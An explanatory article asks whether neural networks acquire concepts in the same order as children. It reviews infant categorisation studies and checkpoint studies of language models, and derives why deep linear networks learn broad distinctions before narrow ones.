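# Do neural networks acquire concepts in the same order as children?

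## What it means to learn in the same order

Children learn some distinctions before others, in a partly regular order. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, also pick up some distinctions earlier in training than others. Psychologists and computer scientists have compared how children and networks develop since the 1980s. Networks appeal to psychologists because they can stop and examine them at any moment. A reliable order would also help AI researchers predict when a model will acquire a particular concept.

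A concept here is a distinction, such as animal versus plant, that a learner can apply to new cases. Its onset is the age, or the point in training, when a learner first passes a stated test for it. An order of acquisition is the sequence of onsets across a set of concepts or skills.

*The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* (Alessandroni and Rodríguez, 2020), a review of 281 studies, describes an experiment with two-month-olds. One group looked at pictures of different cats and then at a new cat beside a rabbit, an elephant or a dog. They showed no preference for the other animal. A second group looked at a range of mammals, and these infants did treat a piece of furniture as different from a new mammal. On this test, two-month-olds make the broad distinction between mammals and furniture but not the narrower one between cats and other mammals.

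In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word of a text, from scratch. They tested each copy every 100 training steps to find when it began to rate the correct verb form ("the boy sings") as more likely than the incorrect one ("the boy sing") in simple sentences, in questions and in sentences with relative clauses. For comparison, they used speech samples from 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and 6 years old, who learn to produce simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. Of the 48 networks, 46 followed the same order, compared with about eight expected by chance. Three skills are a narrow basis for comparison, but the researchers could match only these directly between the children and the models.

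The question is older than language models. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, divided childhood into four stages and placed properly conceptual thought in the third, which begins at about seven. Later psychologists mostly kept the idea that complex abilities build on simple ones. But according to *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025), they largely gave up the sharp stages because studies could not agree on the ages. Frank Keil argued in *Semantic and Conceptual Development* (1979) that children's most general categories form a tree that branches further with age. Susan Carey argued in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) that children reorganise their knowledge of living things during the early school years rather than merely adding facts to it. Around the same time, the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, began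 to model learning with small neural networks. Their best-known early model, by David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986), learned the past tense of English verbs. Timothy Rogers and McClelland combined the two lines of work in *Semantic Cognition* (2004). Their network learned simple facts about plants and animals. It separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and individual species last. The theory of deep linear networks later explained this pattern mathematically.

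### How a network learns

A neural network converts an input, such as the words "the cat sat on the", into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes on the results. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next word.

At the start, the weights are random, so the output is useless. Training repeats a small correction many times. The training program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should acquire, or when. If the distinction between animals and vehicles helps predict the next word, the corrections will tend to build it into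 the weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from a known point in training. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, used 154 checkpoints for each of the eight models in the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The checkpoints run up to training step 143,000, and each step covers about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A researcher who thinks of a new test can give it to every one of these copies, whereas a psychologist can't test a child at an age the child has already passed.

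Researchers often look for a concept in a checkpoint by training a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activity. For example, they might record one layer's activity for a few hundred sentences about animals and as many about plants, train the probe on most of these recordings, and test it on the rest. If the probe sorts the remaining sentences correctly, the activity contains information that distinguishes the two topics, but the network may not use it.

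### How to date a concept

Infants cannot answer questions, so experimenters have to infer concepts from behaviour. The most common method relies on looking time. The experimenter shows an infant pictures from one category, then a new member of that category alongside a member of another. The preference score is the share of looking time the infant spends on the new category, and a score reliably above one half counts as evidence that the infant had grouped the earlier pictures. In a sequential touching task, an older infant gets, for example, eight toys, four from each of two categories, and the experimenter checks whether the infant touches members of the same category one after another more often than chance would predict. Sorting tasks are more demanding because the child has to move the toys into separate groups. Once children speak, researchers can ask them to name things, but for large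 numbers of toddlers they rely on parents to fill in a standard checklist of the words their child says. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it.

These methods can give ages of onset for the same concept that differ by most of a year. In the studies that Alessandroni and Rodríguez collected, infants distinguish animals from vehicles at 3 months by looking time, 6 to 7 months by how long they examine a toy, 9 months by imitation, and about 12 months by sequential touching. In the imitation task, infants who have watched an experimenter give a toy dog a drink do the same with other animals but not with cars. Part of the spread comes from the other skills a task requires. Six-month-olds, for example, do not sort objects, probably because they lack the motor skills. The methods also require different amounts of knowledge, and a longer look may reflect only basic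 attention. Small changes to the procedure also affect the results. When Kadlaskar, Waxman and Seidl (2020), in *Does Human Touch Facilitate Object Categorization in 6-to-9-Month-Old Infants?*, showed infants a series of pictures, only the infants whose caregivers touched them lightly in time with the pictures formed the category.

An order of acquisition means little unless the same test is used for every concept. In studies that measure infants' looking, three-month-olds appear to have categories as narrow as cat or chair. Sequential touching tests, which track the order in which children touch objects, give later ages. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reports that 18-month-olds separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses in these tests, and that children made such fine distinctions only by 30 months. A researcher who used looking to date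 the broad category and touching to date the narrow one would find that the broad one came first, almost regardless of what children know.

Networks can be measured much more finely, but the same difficulty arises. The simplest criterion is an accuracy threshold. Evanson and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and scored a pair as correct if the model assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability. When they compared the models with children, they counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed 55 percent, where guessing would score 50. But a model can pass such a test by using a shortcut. The models never rose above chance on relative clauses in which a nearby noun pointed to the wrong verb form, so their apparent success at the hardest of the three skills came from a rule of thumb about neighbouring words. A probe may give yet another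 date for when a skill was learned, since a distinction can be detected in a network's activity before it affects the output.

For single words, the usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that occurred. In base 2, a word given a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked the surprisal of 611 words from the parents' checklist through training. They counted each word as learned at the step where its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest level. The halfway mark is modeled on the 50 percent criterion for children. Other cutoffs can produce different orders, and *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) also reports an average over ten cutoffs.

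The two criteria are less alike than their wording suggests. "Half" refers to a share of all children in one, and to half of a single model's fall in surprisal in the other. Parents also mark whether a child says "dog", whereas low surprisal means that a model expects "dog" in the right places in a text. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) adds that surprisal reflects how difficult a word is on one occasion, while age of acquisition reflects the outcome of many encounters with it. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, call the assumption that connects a measure on a model to a measure on people a "linking hypothesis", and want researchers to test it separately for every task.

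### Sequence, curve and cause

"The same order" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that networks and children start to learn concepts in the same sequence. This assumes that different networks share an order. Evanson and colleagues tested that assumption on a wider set of 64 language tests and found that the rankings of any two of their models correlated at 0.74 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

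A stronger claim is that the learning curves have the same shape. A hard skill may start to improve only after the easier ones are learned, or all skills may improve from the start at different speeds. Both patterns can produce the same milestones in the same order, so knowing when each skill crosses a threshold is not enough to distinguish them. In the GPT-2 models, the skills improved in parallel, and scores were rising on 95 percent of the tests within the first 300 steps. Researchers cannot test children nearly often enough to draw curves that detailed.

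Vocabulary is an exception, because many parents' reports are available. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated reports on 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each hour of listening contributes as much as the one before, and the odds double between 12 and 24 months. The estimates of κ for children were between 10.6 and 13.3, which implies that the odds rise more than a thousandfold over the same year. GPT-2 models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values of κ close to 1. Some of the children's acceleration may come from a growing ability to speak, which parents' reports cannot separate from knowledge of words. Even so, a child and a network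 could learn words in the same order while differing greatly in how much their learning accelerates.

The claim that matters most for prediction is that the order has the same causes in children and networks. Chang and Bergen found that children and all four of the networks they trained learned frequent words earlier. But frequency alone accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in when the networks learned words, and only about 1 percent in children. Children learn words for concrete things early, while concreteness had no detectable effect in the networks. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly by predicting children's ages of acquisition from frequency, concreteness and word class, then adding the order in which language models had learned the words. Adding that order did not improve the prediction.

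Some writers infer a shared cause from a shared order of learning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the internal representations of language models change during training in parallel with the maturing brain, and suggests that the structure of language may constrain any system that learns it. That is possible, but simple sentences are also more common than complicated ones, and Evanson and colleagues point out that their result could come from frequency, complexity or both. If the order depends on frequency, it should change when the training text changes.

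### What a finished model cannot show

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) grades finished models on Piaget's stages of child development, without tracking how they change during training. Its 1,220 multiple-choice questions cover ten abilities, from knowing that a ball under a cloth is still there (first stage) to planning a series of actions (fourth stage). Wang and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and used their answers to convert the models' scores into ages. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored like a 20-year-old, and OPT-6.7B, a much smaller model from Meta, like a child of six and a half. Scores tended to be lower on the later stages, which Wang and colleagues regard as consistent with humans.

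Falling scores show which questions are harder for the finished model, but not when it became able to answer them. An ability with a score of 95 may have developed late and quickly, while one with a score of 60 may have developed early and then stopped improving. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, adults in the same study scored 84 on empathy, a second-stage ability, and 100 on deduction from hypothetical rules, a fourth-stage ability, but nobody would infer that people learn this kind of deduction before empathy. GPT-4's scores also depart from the order of the stages, with 99 on the same kind of deduction and 79 on reversing an operation, a third-stage ability. The progression from OPT to GPT-4 doesn't show how a single model develops, because these are separate models that differ in size and training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any model at different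 points in its training.

Failures are somewhat more informative. Luo and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did nearly as well as humans at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which children can do at about three. If both tests measure what they should, the model either acquired the later ability without the earlier one or acquired the earlier one and then lost it. Researchers would have to test checkpoints from training to tell which happened, and to find the order in which a model acquired the abilities it does have.

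Few studies use intermediate checkpoints. Shah and Varma warned in 2025 that most research examines only the final checkpoint, and Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues still described the field in much the same way in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026). One obstacle is a shortage of suitable models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) relied mainly on Pythia because hardly any other model family offered both several sizes and checkpoints from early in training. Small models help fill the gap. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) tests 19 checkpoints from the training of a small model on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child takes in by the age of 12.

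The order in which abilities appear across a model's checkpoints may reflect the order of its training texts. Shah and colleagues found that Pythia's grammar improved mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and its performance on abstract pattern puzzles between 1 and 20 billion. They call this weakly consistent with children, who acquire language before school and go on improving at abstract reasoning through adolescence. The pattern held across all eight model sizes, but every size processed the same texts in the same order. If the texts that train reasoning happened to come late, reasoning would come late in all eight models. Shah and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Shah and Varma repeat the warning for developmental studies of language models in general. Researchers can avoid this problem by training several copies on the same texts in different orders. Evanson and colleagues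 gave each of their 48 models different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the data, so the order of the texts cannot explain the sequence they found. The choice of texts still could, because all 48 learned from the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

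## How children's categories develop

Psychologists have found two orders in which children learn categories. In studies of what infants look at and touch, broad categories such as animal and vehicle usually come first, and narrower ones such as dog follow. In studies where older children sort or name pictures, dog and car come before animal and vehicle. Anyone comparing children with networks has to choose between these orders, and so needs to know why they differ.

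### Sorting and naming

Everyday categories are nested. For example, a kitchen chair is a chair, and a chair is a piece of furniture. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) argued that people find one level more natural than the others, and called it the basic level. Chair is a basic category, furniture is the superordinate category above it, and kitchen chair is a subordinate category below it.

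Their explanation uses cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. If most things with a backrest are chairs, a backrest has high cue validity for chair. A category's total cue validity is the sum of these values over all its features. The total is low for furniture, because a lamp and a bed have little in common, and low for kitchen chairs, because other chairs share most of their features. It is highest for chair, the level in between. The peak can fall at a more general level when people know little about a subject. For the American students in the study, it came at tree, fish and bird rather than at maple, trout and eagle.

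Rosch and colleagues then showed children sets of three photographs and asked which two showed the same kind of thing. In one version, the matching pair showed the same kind of object, such as two cats beside a car. In the other, the pair shared only a broad category, such as a cat and a fish beside a car. Ten three-year-olds did each version. They chose correctly 99 percent of the time in the first and 55 percent in the second, where chance was 33 percent. Four-year-olds scored 100 and 96 percent. Older children sorted 16 pictures into four groups. At five and six, seven of the eight children in each school year succeeded when each group held a single kind of thing, such as four chairs, but only half succeeded when a group mixed kinds, such as tables, chairs, beds and sofas. By age eight, all the children succeeded at both tasks.

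First words follow a similar pattern. In weekly recordings of a girl called Sarah, who was just starting to talk, nearly all the object words that Rosch and colleagues counted were basic-level names. When 30 three-year-olds named pictures, 269 of their 270 answers were basic-level names, including mistakes such as "blueberries" for grapes.

The three-year-olds who matched 99 percent of the basic-level pairs could name only 65 percent of them, so knowing the names does not explain the sorting. In *Order of Acquisition of Subordinate-, Basic-, and Superordinate-Level Categories*, Mervis and Crisafi (1982) took familiar names out of the task by testing children aged two and a half, four, and five and a half with invented objects. The ability to match objects appeared first at the basic level, then at the superordinate level, and last at the subordinate level. Adults also judged how similar the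 objects were, and the more distinct the categories at a level were in these judgments, the earlier children mastered that level. This fits Rosch's explanation, although a toddler may not see the same similarities as an adult.

The experiments with photographs have a flaw, however. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, pointed out that the contrasting pictures always came from a different broad category. A child who saw two cats and a car could find the pair by telling animals from vehicles, without being able to tell a cat from a dog. Three-year-olds often failed to use the contrast between animals and vehicles when the pair was a cat and a fish, so the likeness between two cats clearly helped them. But because no child had to separate cats from dogs, the experiments cannot show that children learn that distinction before they learn to separate animals from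 vehicles.

### Looking and touching

Studies of younger children have compared the levels more fairly. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reports that 16-month-olds playing with a mixed set of toys touched them in an order that separated dogs from cars but not cars from trucks. They seemed to have the category "car" only when the other toys were not vehicles.

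Mandler and McDonough (1993), in *Concept formation in infancy*, measured how long infants aged 7 to 11 months examined a toy from a new category. The 9- and 11-month-olds distinguished animals from vehicles, and the 7-month-olds did so more weakly. The infants also distinguished birds from airplanes, although both had the same texture and similar outstretched wings, which suggests that they were not just comparing shapes. But they did not distinguish dogs from rabbits, or even from fish.

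Vehicles are an exception. The same infants separated cars from motorcycles and from airplanes, so the narrower distinctions appeared no later than the broad one. Yet in a touching task, 18-month-olds failed to separate cars from motorcycles. Children are unlikely to lose this distinction and learn it again, so the tasks must differ in what they require.

The least demanding tests only require infants to look at pictures. *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development* (Quinn and Johnson, 1996) summarises experiments on infants aged three to four months. Infants who had seen a series of cats looked longer at a bird, a horse, a dog, a tiger or even a lioness than at another cat. Infants who had seen several kinds of mammal looked longer at birds, fish and furniture than at a new mammal. By this measure, infants of this age already have both narrow categories,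 such as cats, and broad ones, such as mammals, but the studies don't show which came first.

Mandler argues that infants form two kinds of category. A perceptual category captures what dogs look like, and infants form it automatically by seeing dogs. A conceptual category captures what kind of thing a dog is, and infants form it by paying attention to what things do, for example that animals start moving by themselves and respond to other things. Mandler thinks the conceptual categories start out broad, so an infant can tell a dog from a cat by sight while thinking of both simply as animals.

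Critics replied that infants under one year are too young for concepts, and that one process is a simpler explanation than two. Mandler countered that a purely perceptual account leaves out how infants solve problems, remember events and draw inferences. The distinction between perceptual and conceptual categories makes sense of the conflicting ages, but it needs an independent test for telling the two apart. Otherwise, a researcher could call any narrow category that appears early "perceptual", and no result could count against the theory.

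### Why the tasks give different orders

In a looking experiment, the infant only has to notice that a picture differs from the ones just before it. The infant may have formed the category from those pictures during the few minutes of the experiment. In a sorting experiment, the child has to work out which of many possible connections the experimenter has in mind. Young children often group things by association or by a story, so they might put a dog with a car because dogs ride in cars. Two dogs look so alike that the intended connection is obvious, but the child needs to know something about animals to group a dog with a fish.

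The words children say first also depend on how adults talk. When Rosch and colleagues asked adults to write down the names of pictured objects, they used the basic-level word more than 98 percent of the time, although they also knew the more general and more specific names. Children hear people call a dog "dog" much more often than "animal". Their first words therefore reflect the distinctions adults usually name, and are a poor guide to whether a child can distinguish animals from vehicles.

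### Quinn and Johnson's networks

Quinn and Johnson trained a small neural network on photographs from the infant experiments to find out whether a learner with no prior knowledge would learn broad categories first. They described each picture by 13 measurements, including leg length, tail length and the distance between the eyes. The network passed these through three internal units to ten outputs. Eight outputs stood for cat, dog, elephant, rabbit, chair, table, bed and dresser, and the other two for mammal and furniture. They trained it on 24 pictures, three of each kind, shown one at a time in random order.

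The network separated mammals from furniture after 120 presentations. It recognised elephants after 960, most of the other kinds by 3,600, and chairs only at 7,200. The researchers then changed the set-up to find out why.

One possible reason was that furniture has no face or tail, so nine of the 13 measurements distinguished it from animals. A network trained without those nine learned much more slowly, but it still learned the broad distinction first. It never learned to tell cats from dogs. Infants also fail to tell them apart when the experimenter covers the head and shows only the body.

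Quinn and Johnson also removed the outputs for mammal and furniture, so the network was not trained directly on the broad distinction. After 480 presentations, the average activity of one internal unit was between 0.08 and 0.21 for the four mammals and about 0.8 for all the furniture. The units did not yet separate the individual kinds.

The most informative version of the experiment replaced mammal and furniture with two arbitrary groups. Group A contained cats, elephants, chairs and beds, and group B contained the rest. These groups were just as broad, but the network did not learn them before the narrow categories. Its internal units still separated mammals from furniture first, although the task no longer required that distinction. So breadth alone does not lead the network to learn a category early. Mammals came first as a group because their measurements resemble one another.

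The model is tiny, and the researchers chose the measurements themselves. They argued that this choice matters little, since any reasonable description of the pictures would make two mammals more alike than a mammal and a table. They also predicted that, some time before three months, infants should have broad categories but not yet basic ones. Alessandroni and Rodríguez describe two-month-olds who made only the broad distinction, which fits the prediction well.

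### Newer evidence from looking and brain imaging

Spriet, Abassi and colleagues, in *Visual object categorization in infancy* (2022), left out the usual opening series of pictures to find the categories infants already have. They showed pairs of pictures side by side to 24 four-month-olds, 24 ten-month-olds and 25 nineteen-month-olds, and measured how unevenly each infant divided its looking time between the two. They assumed that infants look for similar amounts of time at things that seem alike to them. The pictures showed faces and bodies of humans and other animals, and large and small objects, both natural and artificial.

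Ten-month-olds separated animate from inanimate things but made none of the narrower distinctions. Nineteen-month-olds also separated humans from other animals, and grouped some narrower categories, such as animal faces and small natural objects. Four-month-olds showed no categories and looked longer at whichever picture was larger, more compact or less elongated. But when Spriet and colleagues made all the objects the same size on the screen and tested 24 new four-month-olds, the infants separated animate from inanimate things.

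These results support the view that broad categories guide infants' attention before narrow ones do, although resizing the pictures moved the first sign of the animate–inanimate distinction from ten months to four. They do not contradict the finding that three-month-olds can tell cats from dogs, because those infants had just seen a series of cats or dogs.

Brain imaging gives different results. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, taken while they were awake and looking at pictures. The pictures showed 12 kinds of thing, including cats, birds, trees and shopping carts, with three examples of each. The researchers compared the activity patterns that the pictures produced in the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use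 to recognise objects.

In two-month-old infants, three different cats already produced more similar patterns than a cat and a bird did. Animate things also produced different patterns from inanimate things, and this broad distinction was about as strong as the narrow ones. Both distinctions remained after the researchers controlled for size, colour and shape. The broad distinction sharpened with age, and its correlation with an ideal animate–inanimate pattern rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

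The brain scans of two-month-olds are hard to reconcile with the simple view that infants start with broad categories and later divide them. If the broad distinction came first in the brain, it did so before two months of age. But a brain scan, like a probe of a neural network, can detect a distinction that the learner does not yet use. Two-month-olds may have enough information in the visual cortex to tell a cat from a bird, while only the difference between animals and furniture is strong enough to affect where they look. The scan results are also averages over many infants, so they do not show that any one infant has all of these categories.

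### Extending a new fact

A more direct way to find out what a category means to a child is to teach the child a fact about one member and see which other things the child applies it to. Mandler and McDonough (1996) used imitation to test whether infants generalise to things that look alike or to things of the same kind. In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, they acted out events with small toys for children of 14, 19 and 24 months. For example, they washed toy dishes in a sink, then gave the child a different sink and a bathtub and watched which one the child used. Fourteen-month-olds did not distinguish between such pairs. They had learned something about a broad class of household things, but not yet which member was for washing dishes.

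In *Conceptual Change in Childhood*, Carey studied the same question in older children by telling them that a person, or a dog, had an unfamiliar organ and asking which other things had it too. Four-year-olds who were told about a person extended the fact to other animals, more readily the more the animal resembled a person. Those who were told about a dog extended it much less, even to people. By about ten, children generalised from dogs roughly as well as from people, and used biological categories as adults do.

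As children get older, they stop extending facts to everything in a broad class, or to everything that resembles a person. Until then, they can form false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. But they do not narrow the range in every case, since ten-year-olds extend a fact about dogs more widely than four-year-olds do. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by analogy with human behaviour, and later build a separate theory of biology in which people are one animal among many. Rogers and McClelland argued that a network could shift in similar ways by gradually learning which properties go together, without anything like a theory.

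### Four explanations

By the second half of the first year, infants' categories are stable enough to guide how they handle objects. But *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* notes that psychologists disagree about which features define these categories and which mental processes produce them.

Statistical learning is the explanation closest to how neural networks learn. On this view, infants pick up on features that occur together, and categories form where those features cluster. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the clusters. Infants who have seen cats treat a dog as something new, but infants who have seen dogs tend to accept a cat as another dog. In *The role of bottom-up processing in perceptual categorization*, French and colleagues (2004) traced this difference to the pictures, in which the dogs varied so much that most cats fell within their range.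 When the researchers chose pictures in which the cats varied more than the dogs, the effect reversed. This is strong evidence about how infants respond to pictures in a laboratory, but it does not show how they learn that dogs eat and breathe.

Supporters of core knowledge think that evolution has prepared the brain for certain categories, such as animals. Spriet and colleagues point out that the visual cortex is organised similarly in monkeys and humans, and that this organisation varies little between people with different visual experience. *What lies behind a baby's eyes*, a statement from CNRS, the French research agency where Spriet and colleagues work, concludes that humans are born with a predisposition to represent categories that matter for survival. This conclusion goes beyond the study's evidence, because the youngest participants were four months old.

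O'Doherty and colleagues found categories in two-month-old infants, who still see poorly, and doubt that experience alone can explain them. But they also found that the infants' brain patterns resembled the activity of an image-recognition network more closely after the network was trained than before. A learner can therefore get the relevant features from images alone, though the researchers leave open whether infants do.

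Carey's explanation is that children hold something like theories, in which a change in one belief forces changes in others. Infants show hints of such reasoning. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, 58 infants saw unfamiliar objects that opened to show what was inside. They grouped the objects by their insides only if the objects had eyes. A small plastic spoon on top did not have this effect. The infants may have expected an animal's insides to matter, which they can hardly have learned by seeing inside animals. But eyes attract infants' attention more than spoons do, so the infants may have just looked more carefully at the objects with eyes.

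Infants' categories may also be broad because their vision is slow. In *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026) measured the brain's electrical response to rapid streams of pictures in 160 infants. Four-month-olds took about seven times as long as adults to categorise objects, and nine-month-olds took three times as long. When adults saw faster streams, designed to imitate infant vision, their brain responses still reflected simple features but partly lost the complex ones needed for fine distinctions. Limited memory could have a similar effect, since an infant who remembers only the outline of earlier pictures cannot compare their details.

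Many findings fit several of these accounts. Quinn and Johnson's model predicts that infants who get less time with each picture will lose narrow categories before broad ones, but slow vision would have the same effect. Better tests would separate the effects of experience from those of age. If slow vision limits young infants, showing them pictures for longer should give them narrower categories immediately. If learning matters more, infants who see an unusual mix of objects should form categories in an unusual order. If categories are innate, they should appear in newborns and change little with what infants see.

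Premature babies could help test whether visual experience drives the development of categories. At the same age counted from the due date, they have had weeks more visual experience than babies born at term, but their brains should be about equally mature. If experience drives the development, the premature babies should be ahead. O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 two-month-olds, 29 of them premature. They pooled the two groups for their main analysis, checked that the results held for full-term babies alone, and plan to compare the groups in later work.

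To test Carey's account, researchers would need to follow the same children for several years and ask them about many biological facts each time. If children build a new theory, their beliefs about eating, breathing, growth and death should change at around the same time, and teaching a child how one of these works should improve the child's answers about the others. If children instead learn one by one which properties go together, each belief should change when the child has met enough examples of it.

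## Why deep networks separate broad categories first

Quinn and Johnson's network separated mammals from furniture early because the mammals' measurements resembled one another. Rogers and McClelland's network separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish. But a simulation shows only what one network did, not whether other networks would have to do the same. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, simplified the network until they could solve its learning exactly. Their formula gives how far the network has learned each distinction at any moment, using only the training data, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights.

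### Items, properties and two layers of weights

The network learns which properties go with which items. A small example has four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

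Each item has its own input unit, which is 1 when the input is that item and 0 otherwise. The inputs therefore don't show that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. The network can learn this only from the items' properties.

A first matrix of weights, W₁, turns the input x into the activity of a hidden layer, h = W₁x. A second matrix, W₂, turns that activity into predicted properties, ŷ = W₂h. The whole network is then

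ŷ = W₂W₁x

The network is deep because it has two layers of weights, and linear because it only multiplies and adds. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so a shallow network with a single matrix could make the same predictions. Any difference between the two networks must therefore come from how they learn.

After each item, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared error:

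ΔW₁ = λW₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ

Here y is the list of correct properties, λ is the learning rate, and the superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. The correction to W₁ contains W₂, and the correction to W₂ contains h, which depends on W₁. So each layer's learning speed depends on what the other layer has already learned.

### Breaking the data into modes

If the learning rate is small, the weights barely change during one pass through the items, so only the combined effect of all the items matters. The data then affect learning only through the correlations between items and properties. In this example, summing over the four items gives the table above.

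Singular value decomposition splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, v, with a pattern over the properties, u, and has a singular value, s, which measures its strength:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

The singular values follow from counting how many properties each pair of items has in common. The canary has three properties in common with itself, two with the salmon (it grows and moves) and one each with the oak and the rose (it grows). The other items follow the same pattern. For each mode, add or subtract these counts according to the signs in its pattern over the items:

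| Mode | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Sum for the canary or oak | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | +, +, +, + | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animal versus plant | +, +, −, − | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary versus salmon | +, −, 0, 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Oak versus rose | 0, 0, +, − | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

A network that had learned only the shared mode would predict each property's average over the four items, regardless of the item: 1 for "grows", ½ for "moves" and "has roots", and ¼ for each unique property. The animal–plant mode raises "moves" to 1 for the animals and lowers it to 0 for the plants, and does the reverse for "has roots". The last two modes assign flying, swimming, bark and petals to the right items.

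Larger networks also begin by predicting the average. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that image-recognition networks learning a hierarchy of categories first match their outputs to how often each answer occurs overall, regardless of the image. They proved that deep linear networks must start this way if each unit has a bias, an adjustable number that does not depend on the input. People learning the same kind of task also relied on overall frequencies at first.

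### How fast each mode grows

Saxe and colleagues rewrote both weight matrices in terms of the modes. In this form each mode develops on its own. Let c be the strength with which W₁ carries a mode, and d the strength with which W₂ carries it. Then

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The network's predictions contain the mode with strength a = cd. If the starting weights are small, c and d are roughly equal, and the two equations combine into one:

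τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Its solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is the strength of the mode in the network after t passes through the data. The singular value s is also the mode's final strength. The starting strength, a₀, is small because the starting weights are small. The time constant τ sets the overall pace and is longer when the learning rate is lower. The number e is about 2.718.

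The curve is S-shaped. While a is tiny, s − a is almost equal to s, so the mode grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ. Growth slows as a approaches s. A mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, the shared mode reaches that point at about 1.49τ and the animal–plant mode at 2.15τ, while the two modes that separate the pairs reach it at 3.45τ. The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

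The shallow network follows a simpler equation, τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the strength of the mode. Its solution is

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ)

Strong modes still grow faster than weak ones here, but their final values are proportionally larger, so all the modes reach half their final values at about 0.69τ. The next table uses both formulas to show each mode's strength in the example as a percentage of its final value.

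| Time | Deep: what all share | Deep: animal versus plant | Deep: within each pair | Shallow: every mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 7 | 2 | 1 | 63 |
| 2τ | 94 | 37 | 5 | 86 |
| 3τ | 100 | 95 | 29 | 95 |
| 4τ | 100 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 5τ | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

Both networks learn the same facts from the same data, but only the deep one learns the broad distinction before the narrow ones. The singular values come from the data, and depth makes the time it takes to learn each distinction depend on its singular value.

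### Why learning comes in jumps

In the deep network, a mode grows in proportion to the strength it already has. If W₂ barely carries the animal–plant distinction, corrections to W₁ do little to improve it, and vice versa. Both layers therefore learn the distinction very slowly at first. Once they carry a little of it, each speeds up the other's learning.

By the formula, a mode takes about 2.2τ/s to jump from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength, however small the starting weights are, but smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before the jump. If a₀ is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the half-strength times in the example become 2.79τ, 4.15τ and 6.91τ. The jumps are then further apart, and more of the training passes with little visible change. As the starting weights approach zero, the share of training time that the jumps take up also approaches zero.

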